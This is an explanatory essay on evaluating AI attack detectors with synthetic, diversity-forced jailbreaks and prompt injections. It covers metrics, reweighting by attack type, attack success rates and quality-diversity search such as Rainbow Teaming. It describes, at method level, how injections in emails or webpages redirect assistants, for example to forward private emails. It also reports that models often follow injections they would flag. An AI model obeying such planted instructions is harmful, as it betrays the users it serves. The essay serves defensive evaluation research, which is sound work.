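# How forced diversity in synthetic attacks affects the evaluation of AI defenses

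## Synthetic attacks, detectors and what a test score is used for

People who misuse large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, mostly do it with text. Some write prompts meant to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot. Others leave instructions in a webpage or an email for someone's AI assistant to come across. Companies that run these models often add a filter to catch such attacks, and they need attacks to test it on. Other AI systems generate many of these test attacks, and developers often push them to make each attack different from the last. A filter's score on such a collection is easy to compute, but it is much harder to tell from that score how the filter would do against real attackers, who have no reason to spread their efforts evenly over every kind of attack a generator can produce.

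### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and detectors

A jailbreak is an attempt by a model's own user to get around the restrictions on the model's output. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) split a typical jailbreak into a wrapper, which makes the model less likely to refuse, and the harmful request inside it. A wrapper that works with many requests is worth sharing, and they believe that most jailbreaks seen in real use so far are reusable in this way.

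Jailbreaks are a type of direct prompt injection, which *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines as an attack in which the user deliberately gives the model malicious input. In indirect prompt injection, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a third party alters something the model will read, such as a document or a webpage, and the person harmed is often the user. Indirect injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text meant only as information can act as a command.

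Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's email, and one newsletter contains an instruction for the assistant to end the summary with a pancake recipe. If the summary ends with the recipe, the injection has worked. A real attacker would want something more harmful. In Shi and colleagues' example, the assistant forwards the user's private emails to the attacker.

A detector is a classifier or a prompted model that labels an input as an attack or as benign. In the example, it would read each email before the assistant does, and the surrounding software would hold back the newsletter. If the detector also flagged an email asking its recipient to send the agenda to the team, that would be a false positive, because the instruction is harmless. Webpages are full of harmless instructions, such as button labels and help text, which is a large part of why detection is hard.

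Some detectors are small models trained for this one job. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) evaluates two released examples, a classifier from ProtectAI and Meta's Prompt-Guard family. Others are general-purpose models given a written policy to apply. Many detectors produce a score and then convert it into a label. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a text detector for webpages. It scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), takes the highest score as the score of the whole page, and flags the page if that score passes a threshold fixed before the test. Developers can also defend an assistant by training its own model to ignore planted instructions.

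### Four numbers from one table

The counts below are invented. A tester gives a detector 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign inputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

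Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal, so calculating it requires knowing what happens to the attacks a detector misses. If the system blocks the 80 of 100 attacks that the detector flags, and 5 of the remaining 20 work on the assistant, the ASR is 5% of attacks. The other 15 get past the detector but still fail. A single model can also recognize an attack and still follow it. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models as both detectors and agents, and in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while carrying out a task, the same model had flagged it when asked only to classify the page.

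Recall and the false-positive rate each use one row of the table, while F1 combines the rows and therefore depends on how many attacks the tester included. If the same detector is tested on 900 attacks and 900 benign inputs, with recall and false-positive rate unchanged, its F1 rises from 0.71 to 0.86. Half of the pages in the benchmark of Chen and colleagues contain an attack, whereas the test set in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) is 17% attacks, so their F1 scores are not comparable.

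A detector's results also depend on its threshold. On webpages in Markdown format, the detector of Chen and colleagues reached an F1 of 93.26 out of 100 while flagging 7.4% of benign pages. With a stricter threshold, it flagged only 0.88% of them, and F1 fell to 90.58. For a company whose traffic is almost entirely benign, the stricter threshold may well be better despite the lower F1. Piet and colleagues avoid this problem by holding every detector's false-positive rate at 1% and comparing the share of jailbreaks missed. Meta's PromptGuard missed 13.1%, while their own detector, which they kept retraining on new data, missed 0.2%.

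A static attack is fixed text that the tester replays whatever the defense does. In an adaptive attack, the author revises the text in response to how the target or its defense behaved.

That difference affects what an ASR measures. In their adaptive tests, Chen and colleagues count an attack on a task as successful if any of up to 64 attempts reaches the goal. Shi and colleagues report the share of simulated private records extracted by the best single attack their search produced. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) report what share of the prompts kept by their search draw an unsafe reply. All three call the result an attack success rate, but a figure of 90% would mean something different in each.

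### Why testers write their own attacks

The obvious way to test a detector is on real attacks. Chen and colleagues did something close to this, and their account shows why few others do. They used a classifier and a list of suspicious phrases to pick out about 1.15 million candidates from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. After removing duplicates, they had three AI models judge every page twice, and kept a page only if at least four of the six votes found an injection. About 58,000 pages, or 5.3%, survived. Since the candidates were already suspicious, the share of ordinary pages that carry an injection is presumably much lower.

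The six votes are also a sign of how difficult it is to decide what counts as an attack. Piet and colleagues used a public collection of jailbreaks from the wild, found its labels inaccurate, and had to relabel much of it by hand.

Privacy also limits what data researchers can use and publish. Piet and colleagues consider testing directly on model providers' traffic the most accurate method, but rule it out because of restrictions on user data. Chen and colleagues had to rewrite everything around the injection to remove names, brands and contact details before publishing their pages, and about a sixth of the pages failed the checks at that step.

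Observed attacks also go out of date. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection from 2023 and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Among the distinct injections that Chen and colleagues collected, the share that tried to give the agent a new role rose from 21% in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026.

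A synthetic attack, one that a program, a model or a researcher writes for a test or for training, avoids most of these problems. Its author knows that it is an attack, it exposes nobody's data, and more can always be produced. People can write such attacks by hand, but slowly. Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections against Gemini manually, then could not keep up with new versions of the model. Language models can write them faster. In an early demonstration, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Only 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but that still came to 18,444 failures.

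### Why they force the attacks to differ

With a success rate of 3.7%, most of the questions fail, so the natural next step is to reward the generator for attacks that work. Perez and colleagues did so with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving it a numerical reward for good results. In the most aggressive setting, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The generator mostly repeated one kind of question that worked, which asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

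Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, explain why this happens. Once training has turned up a few effective attacks, repeating them earns as much as finding new ones, and nothing in the reward favors an attack that the generator has not tried before. They therefore changed the reward, roughly, to

reward = effect on the target − drift from the starting model + randomness + novelty,

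with a weight on each of the last three terms. Novelty is higher the less an attack resembles all earlier ones, both in its word sequences and in its meaning, as a separate language model represents it. In their first experiment the new generator was about as successful as its rivals and produced more varied attacks. They also report that randomness alone did little to widen the range of effective attacks.

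The narrowing also occurs with newer models. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender in alternation, rewarding the attacker only for success. In three runs, the spread of attacks on the same harmful request, measured as the average distance between numerical representations of their texts, fell to 61% to 63% of its original value. Meanwhile, the ASR of first attempts against the original, untrained defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Variety first increased in two of the runs, and Tava decided when to stop after looking at interim results, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the change. Tava also did not run a comparison with a novelty reward.

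Tava set out to reproduce a finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that their attacker had converged on a narrow set of framings. They suspect that this is why the defender trained against it performed poorly against other kinds of jailbreaks. Standard remedies, which make the choice of individual words more random, did not help. They argue that the generator needs to be rewarded for new strategies.

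Diversity-forcing is any rule that rewards a generator for producing attacks unlike those it already has, or requires it to. It includes novelty rewards and quality-diversity search, the method of Samvelyan and colleagues, which keeps the best attack found for each of many types. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a reward for being unlike a set of reference attacks slightly lowered the ASR within the domain the generator had trained on and raised it outside that domain, but training collapsed with some settings. These drawbacks are usually worth accepting for someone looking for weaknesses, since a developer learns very little from the hundredth variation on "invisible".

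### Three uses of a test set

Samvelyan and colleagues name two uses for a varied set of attacks: diagnosing a model's weaknesses and training it to resist them. A third use is estimating how well a defense will work in deployment. All three can start from the same set of attacks, but each requires the set to have different properties.

When the goal is to find weaknesses, one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the proportion of successes hardly matters. Samvelyan and colleagues filled a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack, and about 92% of the resulting 100 prompts drew an unsafe reply from one of Meta's Llama 2 models. This is strong evidence that the model had weak points almost everywhere in the grid, but the search kept only the strongest prompt it found for each square, so the result is not evidence that 92% of jailbreak attempts would succeed.

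Synthetic attacks used for training should be judged by whether they improve the defense against attacks it has not seen, which makes variety appealing. Shi and colleagues used one of their generators mainly to produce thousands of injections in different styles and scenarios to train Gemini 2.5, and *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) describes a similar effort to train models on synthetic injections from many contexts. A slightly odd mixture need not do much harm, as long as the trained defense is then tested on other data.

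The proportions of different attacks in a test set matter when its score is used as an estimate. A company that wants to know what share of next month's attacks its detector will catch needs a test set in which each type of attack is about as common as it will be next month. Perez and colleagues advised developers to examine small groups of failures as well as large ones, since a failure that is rare among generated questions may be common in deployment. They took a clean result as evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases". Chen and colleagues object that existing prompt injection benchmarks use synthetic injections, and that the scores may not indicate performance in deployment because attacks on real websites may follow a different distribution.

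Scores on a test set built from realistic data may still not match a detector's performance in deployment. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* uses a test set of 770 real benign inputs from chatbots that the Singapore public service runs, and 159 attacks that an automated generator refined against such chatbots. People selected the benign inputs by hand and deliberately included legitimate requests that look like attacks, so the false-positive rate on this set is probably higher than on everyday traffic. Recall depends on which attacks the generator happened to find and which types its operators asked for.

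There is still a serious case for using varied attacks to estimate performance. Nobody knows what mixture of attacks will arrive next month, and the results of Piet and colleagues show how quickly a detector fitted to last month's mixture can fall behind. NIST also notes that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and can miss what attackers with more time or luck would find. A detector that does well across many types of attack depends less on anyone's guess about which types will be common. But its score is still an average, and the generator and its rules determine the weights. A detector can get the same score whether it misses a type nobody uses or the type everybody uses. It therefore remains an open question whether developers can also use a set of attacks built to find weaknesses, and chosen for its variety, to predict how a defense will do against the attackers it meets.

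## Theory: what a detection rate estimates when attacks are chosen for variety

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose that attacks fall into k types, that type i makes up a share wᵢ of the attacks a detector will meet, and that the detector's recall on that type is rᵢ. The share of all these attacks that it will flag is

deployment recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

The shares are the deployment mix, meaning the proportions of attack types in real use. A test set with equally many attacks of each of the k types replaces each share with 1/k. Quality-diversity search produces such a set by design, because its archive, the table where it stores attacks, has one place for each type, however common that type is in real use.

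This substitution can reverse a comparison. The numbers below are invented.

| Attack type | Share of real attacks | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Less common | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Rare | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Deployment recall | | 0.912 | 0.670 |
| Equal-weight average | | 0.593 | 0.833 |
| Worst type | | 0.10 | 0.60 |

In deployment, A would catch about 91 of every 100 attacks and B only 67, but on the equal-weight set B scores 24 percentage points higher than A. Both measurements are correct. They differ because they average the same recalls with different weights.

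Deployment recall minus equal-weight recall equals k times the covariance between share and recall across the types. An equal-weight set therefore understates the deployment recall of a detector like A, which does best on common attacks, and overstates that of a detector like B, which does worst on them. The two averages agree if recall is uncorrelated with share, but there is little reason to expect that, since a developer who trains on observed attacks will have the most examples of the common types.

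Equal weights have a justification when the mix of attack types is unknown. If an evaluator is equally uncertain about every type, the expected share of each is 1/k, so the equal-weight average is the expected deployment recall. But this average depends on how the evaluator divides attacks into types. If the evaluator splits the rare type into two, and each detector's recall on both is the same as on the original, A's average falls from 0.593 to 0.470 and B's rises from 0.833 to 0.863, although neither the detectors nor the attackers have changed.

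### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Software engineers debated much the same question in the 1990s. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two ways to test a program. In debug testing, the tester looks for inputs likely to make the program fail, so that someone can fix the bugs. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the distribution expected in use and observes whether the program fails.

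A program's failure probability in use is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that make it fail, where an input's probability is the chance that a user enters it. This is the recall formula with single inputs in place of attack types. Operational testing draws inputs with the same probabilities as in use, so the proportion of tests that fail estimates the sum directly. If testers choose inputs in any other way, the failure rate in the test "bears no necessary relation" to the rate in use.

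Frankl and colleagues found that debug testing can leave a program more reliable than operational testing does. In their simplest model, a program has one failure region, a set of inputs that a single fix would repair. Each user input falls in this region with probability q, and each debug test does with probability d. After T tests, with any discovered failure fixed, the expected failure probability is q(1 − d)ᵀ for debug testing and q(1 − q)ᵀ for operational testing. With q = 0.001, d = 0.01 and 100 tests, these are 0.00037 and 0.00090. For the same number of tests, debug testing gives the lower expected failure probability whenever d is larger than q, meaning that the tester's guesses about where the program fails find the failure region more often than ordinary use does.

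When a program has several failure regions, debug testing can be the less effective method, because it may find many failures that users would hardly ever encounter. For very reliable programs, it is the only kind of testing with much chance of finding the remaining failures, but it cannot show how reliable the repaired program is.

Forcing diversity is debug testing in this sense. It may well help a developer improve a detector faster than a sample of last month's traffic would, but it doesn't estimate the detector's recall in use.

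### Putting the real proportions back

A tester who has separate results for each attack type can correct the weights, much as pollsters do when their sample contains too few young people. The tester measures recall on the synthetic attacks of each type, multiplies it by that type's share of real attacks, and adds up the products. This raises detector A's estimated recall from 0.593 to 0.912 and requires no new tests. The method rests on three assumptions.

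One assumption is that the tester knows each type's share of real attacks. These shares are hard to obtain, but a comparison may not need exact ones. For example, if the two less common types keep their ratio of nine to one, A scores higher than B as long as the most common type makes up at least about 45% of attacks.

The test set must also contain every type, because weighting cannot make up for a type with no results. If 10% of real attacks belong to missing types, and A's recall on the rest is 0.912, its overall recall could be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.92. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which sorts existing prompt injection benchmarks by user task, attack instruction and how the attack reaches the model, warns that testing on one benchmark does not establish coverage of the wider range of attacks. Even a large benchmark may not provide that coverage. One collection the paper examines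 has 208,095 unique attacks, all from a competition against an email assistant. Another benchmark covers only attacks spread over several pieces of content, which work only when an agent processes the pieces together.

The last assumption is that synthetic and real attacks of the same type are equally easy to detect. Suppose the generator's attacks of the common type are harder to detect than real ones, so that A flags only 70% of them. Reweighting then gives A a score of 0.688, even if the tester knows the shares exactly.

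The reweighted score is also imprecise when there is only one attack per type, as in an archive. Each measured recall is then either 0 or 1, and one attack of the common type determines 80% of the score. For detector B, the standard error would be about 0.39, compared with about 0.04 for 100 independently drawn attacks per type.

### Estimating what the search has missed

Ecologists have a similar problem with missing types when they estimate how many species a survey has overlooked. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which runs a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs. The central estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the chance that the next individual sampled belongs to a new species. It equals the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of individuals sampled. If five program behaviors each appear exactly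 once in 10,000 inputs, the chance that the next input will produce a new behavior is about 0.05%. When no input has exposed a vulnerability, this is also an estimated upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that the next input will expose one.

The same calculation would work for a random sample of observed attacks. If 12 types appear exactly once each among 1,000 attacks, about 1.2% of further attacks from the same traffic should belong to types not yet seen. The calculation does not work for an archive that keeps one attack per type, because every type in it appears once and the estimate is always 100%, however thorough the search was.

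The generator's full log of attempts would help only partly. Böhme's estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate, and they assume that the chances of producing each kind of input stay roughly constant during the run, which isn't true of a fuzzer that builds on its own discoveries. In Böhme's experiments the resulting bias shrank as inputs accumulated. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers without feedback substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer uses feedback, so an engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early.

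When the inputs are independent, the usual estimate instead overstates the remaining risk. Lee and Böhme (2025) point out in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that a single input can reach a thousand new parts of a program at once, and the usual estimate counts every part. They count the input once, and their median error was a fifth as large. Attack generators that modify their earlier successes resemble fuzzers that use feedback, so a long stretch without new successes is presumably weaker evidence of safety than the usual estimate suggests.

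### Attacks kept because they worked

Generators usually keep the attacks that succeed, and which attacks succeed depends on the target. Suppose detectors X and Y each flag 80% of everything a generator writes, while detector Z flags 60%. If a tester keeps only the attacks that X misses, X scores zero. Z still scores 60% if its mistakes are unrelated to X's. But if Y shares a base model with X and misses three quarters of what X misses, Y scores 25%. Z then ranks first, even though it flags the smallest share of the full set.

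*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports both distortions in tests of language understanding. The study used 18 models in turn to filter the easy examples out of four datasets. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and models did much worse on sets filtered with the same pretrained model. Some of the changes in ranking were probably noise because the filtered scores were close together, which is also a reason not to rank models on such a set.

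One precaution is to avoid testing models that helped build the attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried different configurations of each attack on three models, selected the configurations with the highest ASR (the share of attacks that drew an unsafe response), and barred any model used in this work from the test. One model was tested anyway, although it had helped generate one of the attacks and was one of the three used for selection, so its measured loss of safety under attack may be too high. They calculate that dropping that attack would not change the model's grade, but this does not correct for the model's part in selecting configurations of the other attacks.

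Reweighting the types cannot undo the effect of selecting attacks for their success, because that selection happens within each type. The selection is about as strong as possible in a quality-diversity archive, which keeps only the best attack of each type. Even a defense that had no part in the search faces attacks chosen for their effect on another system, and how hard they are for that defense depends on how much the two systems' weaknesses overlap.

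### Rare attacks and false alarms

Recall also leaves out the benign inputs, which make up nearly all of the traffic. If a share π of inputs are attacks, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Among a million pages, it would flag 95 of the 100 attacks and 49,995 of the 999,900 benign pages. Its precision would be about 0.2%, or more than 500 false alarms for every attack it catches. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

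Published detectors show the same drop in precision when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the precision of one prompt injection detector falls from 0.893 when a tenth of inputs are injections to 0.070 when one in a thousand is, and another's falls from 0.813 to 0.038. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks a random attack above a random benign case 88% of the time. If 2% of cases are attacks, it raises about 12 false alerts for every true one, and if 0.1% are, its precision is 0.4%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, although a detector with that rate would still have precision below 1% if one input in 10,000 were an attack.

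The false-positive rate is also a weighted average, over kinds of benign input. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* finds that the mix of benign cases affects precision as much as the rarity of attacks does, because detectors are more likely to flag a benign case if it resembles an attack. Making the attacks more varied does not address this. In the example with one attack in 10,000 pages, raising recall from 0.60 to 0.95 would multiply precision by about 1.6, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would multiply it by more than 45.

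### What an attack success rate estimates

Attack success rates (ASRs) have the same problem of weights, and the definition of success adds another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares a jailbreak test to a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one, doctors care about these figures because they estimate what would happen to other patients. An ASR likewise estimates some quantity in a wider population, but testers often don't say which quantity.

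To define that quantity, they propose that testers specify a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- success criteria, which determine whether a response to a given request counts as undesirable
- a goal distribution, which assigns probabilities to the harmful requests an attacker might make
- conditions, which cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and method.

These and a rule for combining repeated attempts define an attack success probability. The tester estimates this probability from a finite list of requests, using a person or program, called the judge, to decide whether each attempt succeeded.

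They argue that comparing two ASRs is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, unlike, for example, two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR measures the probability it stands for.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with attack success rates of 89% and 31% of requests, was not coherent. The judge scored the most promising of 392 responses to each request for the method with the higher rate, but only a single response to each request for the other.

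They then measured the effect of repetition alone. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling configurations, which control how random the responses are, and drew 49 responses to each request under each configuration. The probability that a single response succeeded stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures, where responses are most random. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature. More randomness made success less likely for many requests but raised the probability for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and even a slight probability can produce a success over many attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

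In a further test, they sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give little evidence that the jailbreak methods work better than repeating the original request.

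Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that such choices can reverse rankings. One method led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 after they changed the search and allowed each method five responses per request. The choice of judge made an even larger difference. When requests were translated into less widely used languages, a judge that looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of them as successful attacks, while a language model that assessed the answers counted 2.7%. In many cases, the target model had only translated the request back into English.

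The list of requests can also cause measurement errors. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that another study treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities, and they consider one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. They also show that a judge's errors need not cancel out. If the true success probability is α, and the judge recognizes a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, the expected attack success rate (ASR) is tα + f(1 − α). In their example, two systems both have a true success probability of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

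For attacks chosen for variety, the goal distribution is the hardest part to justify. Testers rarely state one, so the generator's list of types sets it by default. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a similar problem with comparing one model's ASR across areas such as crime and adult content. The comparison makes sense if the requests in each area follow the distribution of harmful requests from actual users. Otherwise, the test may just be harder in one area. Their formal definition assigns probabilities to goals, so a tester who wants to estimate deployment recall would also need probabilities for techniques, the ways of constructing an attack. They exempt red teaming that serves only as an "existence proof" of a failure.

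### If attackers choose the weakest point

A security engineer may object that what matters is recall on the worst type, not the deployment mix, because attackers look for whatever gets through. Once they learn that detector A misses 90% of the rare type, that type will become more common. Recall on the worst type is 0.60 for B and 0.10 for A. Attackers can also keep trying. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 independent attempts.

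This is a good reason to distrust a forecast based on last month's mix, but it does not justify using the equal-weight average. A detector with recalls of 1, 1 and 0 on three attack types averages 0.67, which is higher than the average for a detector that catches 60% of every type, even though an attacker who knows the first detector's weakness will always get past it. The worst case may also be worse than the lowest recall in a test set, since attackers may use something the generator never tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that defenses quickly beat the static attacks in AgentDojo, a popular prompt injection benchmark.

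To claim that a detector will catch 90% of next month's attacks, a developer therefore needs an estimate of deployment recall and some reason to think the mix of attack types will stay the same. To claim that the detector has no serious gap, the developer needs the recall for every type, and the claim covers only the types and attacks tested. The equal-weight average describes performance on an attack whose type is picked at random from the list. It can help compare versions of one detector on a fixed list, but it does not forecast recall in deployment. A claim that most alarms will be genuine requires knowing the detector's precision at the real rate of attacks.

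Real attackers probably fall somewhere between a fixed mix and a perfect search for weaknesses. Suppose some of them find and use the attack type that the detector catches least often, while the rest keep to the original mix. In the example, A stays ahead of B until about a third of attackers do this. The comparison also depends on how much damage each missed attack does. Frankl and colleagues count all failures equally but acknowledge that their consequences can differ greatly. If a missed attack of the rare type does more than about 15 times as much damage as any other missed attack, B prevents more damage than A even under the original mix.

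## How quality-diversity search generates attacks

The way the search fills an archive gives every attack type equal weight. Samvelyan and colleagues' method, Rainbow Teaming, is the usual reference point for such searches against language models. It adapts MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015.

MAP-Elites sorts possible solutions into cells by features the user chooses. In each round, it picks a stored solution at random, alters it, scores the result and determines its cell. It stores the new solution there if the cell is empty, or replaces the existing solution if the new one scores higher.

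### One round of Rainbow Teaming

The grid in the main experiments crosses risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, with attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. A round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random and a target cell for the new prompt. It favors target cells whose current prompts score low on Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt to fit the target's risk category, and then rewrites it again to fit the attack style.
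3. A filter discards the new prompt if it shares too many word sequences with the old one. This removes about 24% of new prompts.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. Another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the target cell and decides which is more unsafe. It does so several times, with the order swapped, and the majority decides.
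6. If the new answer wins, the new prompt replaces the old one.

After 2,000 rounds, the archive contains 100 prompts. The researchers define the attack types, but the form each type takes depends on what the mutator writes. Because the program chooses the cell before the mutator writes the prompt, it needs no classifier to sort prompts into cells. Samvelyan and colleagues consider this an advantage because classifiers can make mistakes, but no step in the loop checks that a prompt filed under role play uses role play.

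Rewriting prompts from one cell for use in another is important to the method. A variant that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that rewrote prompts only within their own cells both had lower success rates. An attack that works in one cell is evidently a good starting point for another. Rewriting across cells also makes many of the 100 prompts related, so they provide less evidence than 100 independently written attacks would.

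The filter limits this copying. Without it, the ASR (here the share of stored prompts that draw an unsafe reply) rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of word overlap within the archive rose from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search reused its best prompts in many cells. The filter compares only a prompt's wording with its parent's, so a generator can pass it by rewording the parent.

### Results from 2024

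With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate against a small Llama 3 model was about the same as against Llama 2, and it reached 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models are now old, but Samvelyan and colleagues also used each archive against other models, and that result is more lasting. In the table, a prompt counts as successful if Llama Guard labels at least one of four replies unsafe.

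| Archive built against | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, an archive was half as successful against another model as against its original target. When the search targets each model directly, the four open models look about equally vulnerable, with attack success rates between 90% and 96%. A tester with only the Mistral archive would find Llama 2 almost immune, with a success rate of 1%, although a search aimed at Llama 2 succeeds in 95% of cells.

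The researchers also used the attacks for training. They built 15 archives against Llama 2 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three. The ASR fell from 92% to 0.3%. Then they ran the whole search again on the trained model, and the ASR of the new archive was 39%. The training clearly helped, but the ASR from the new search was more than a hundred times higher than the ASR from the static test.

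This experiment did not compare training on varied attacks with training on an equal number of similar ones, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from variety. Shihab and Afrin (2026) studied this question in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, but for models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. Training on attacks from an archive reduced the rate of successful attacks from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. They attribute the gain to the use of attacks in training, not to the archive's diversity.

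### QD-score and coverage

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train models to write attacks instead of rewriting stored prompts. They use four attack-writing models and give each one a share of the attack styles. In training, a model receives a risk category and a style, and its reward is

reward = toxicity × probability of the requested risk × probability of the requested style,

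averaged over the target's replies. Toxicity is the probability that Llama Guard assigns to the reply being unsafe. Llama Guard also labels the risk category, and a general-purpose language model labels the style.

To compare methods, Wang and colleagues put each method's prompts in a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 styles, keep the most toxic prompt in each of the 154 cells, and compute two numbers:

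QD-score = sum of the toxicity scores of all stored prompts

coverage = number of occupied cells / 154.

The highest possible QD-score is therefore 154. This version of coverage includes cells whose prompts fail. For example, public attack prompts occupied 12% of the cells against Gemma-2-9B, with a QD-score of 2.2, so the average toxicity in those cells was only about 0.12. Shihab and Afrin distinguish visitation coverage, the share of cells where the search tried something, from exploit coverage, the share where it found a working attack. Only exploit coverage counts weaknesses, so "coverage" means exploit coverage from here on. *AutoPI* (2026) cites Rainbow Teaming's grid as the precedent for its coverage measure for prompt injection.

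The table gives the QD-score of each method, with the share of occupied cells in parentheses. Ruby Teaming is a successor to Rainbow Teaming that stores more of its past successes. REINFORCE and GFlowNets both train a model to write attacks. REINFORCE trains it only for success, while GFlowNets train it to sample varied attacks in proportion to their reward.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
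|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

The new method leads on all three targets, though the comparison favors it somewhat because its reward contains the labels that determine the score. Wang and colleagues relabeled the styles with a model that played no part in the training. Their QD-scores fell by between 2% and 10%, and their method still came first. But they kept Llama Guard's toxicity scores, so this check tests the style labels and not whether the attacks worked. They also did not test how much the results depend on the list of styles, leaving that for later work.

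Rainbow Teaming's figures in this table are surprisingly low, given that the method filled its grid in the original experiments. The setups differ in several ways, but part of the reason may be that a separate model assigns each prompt to a cell here, whereas the mutator's instructions determined the cell in the original.

### Other rules for what counts as different

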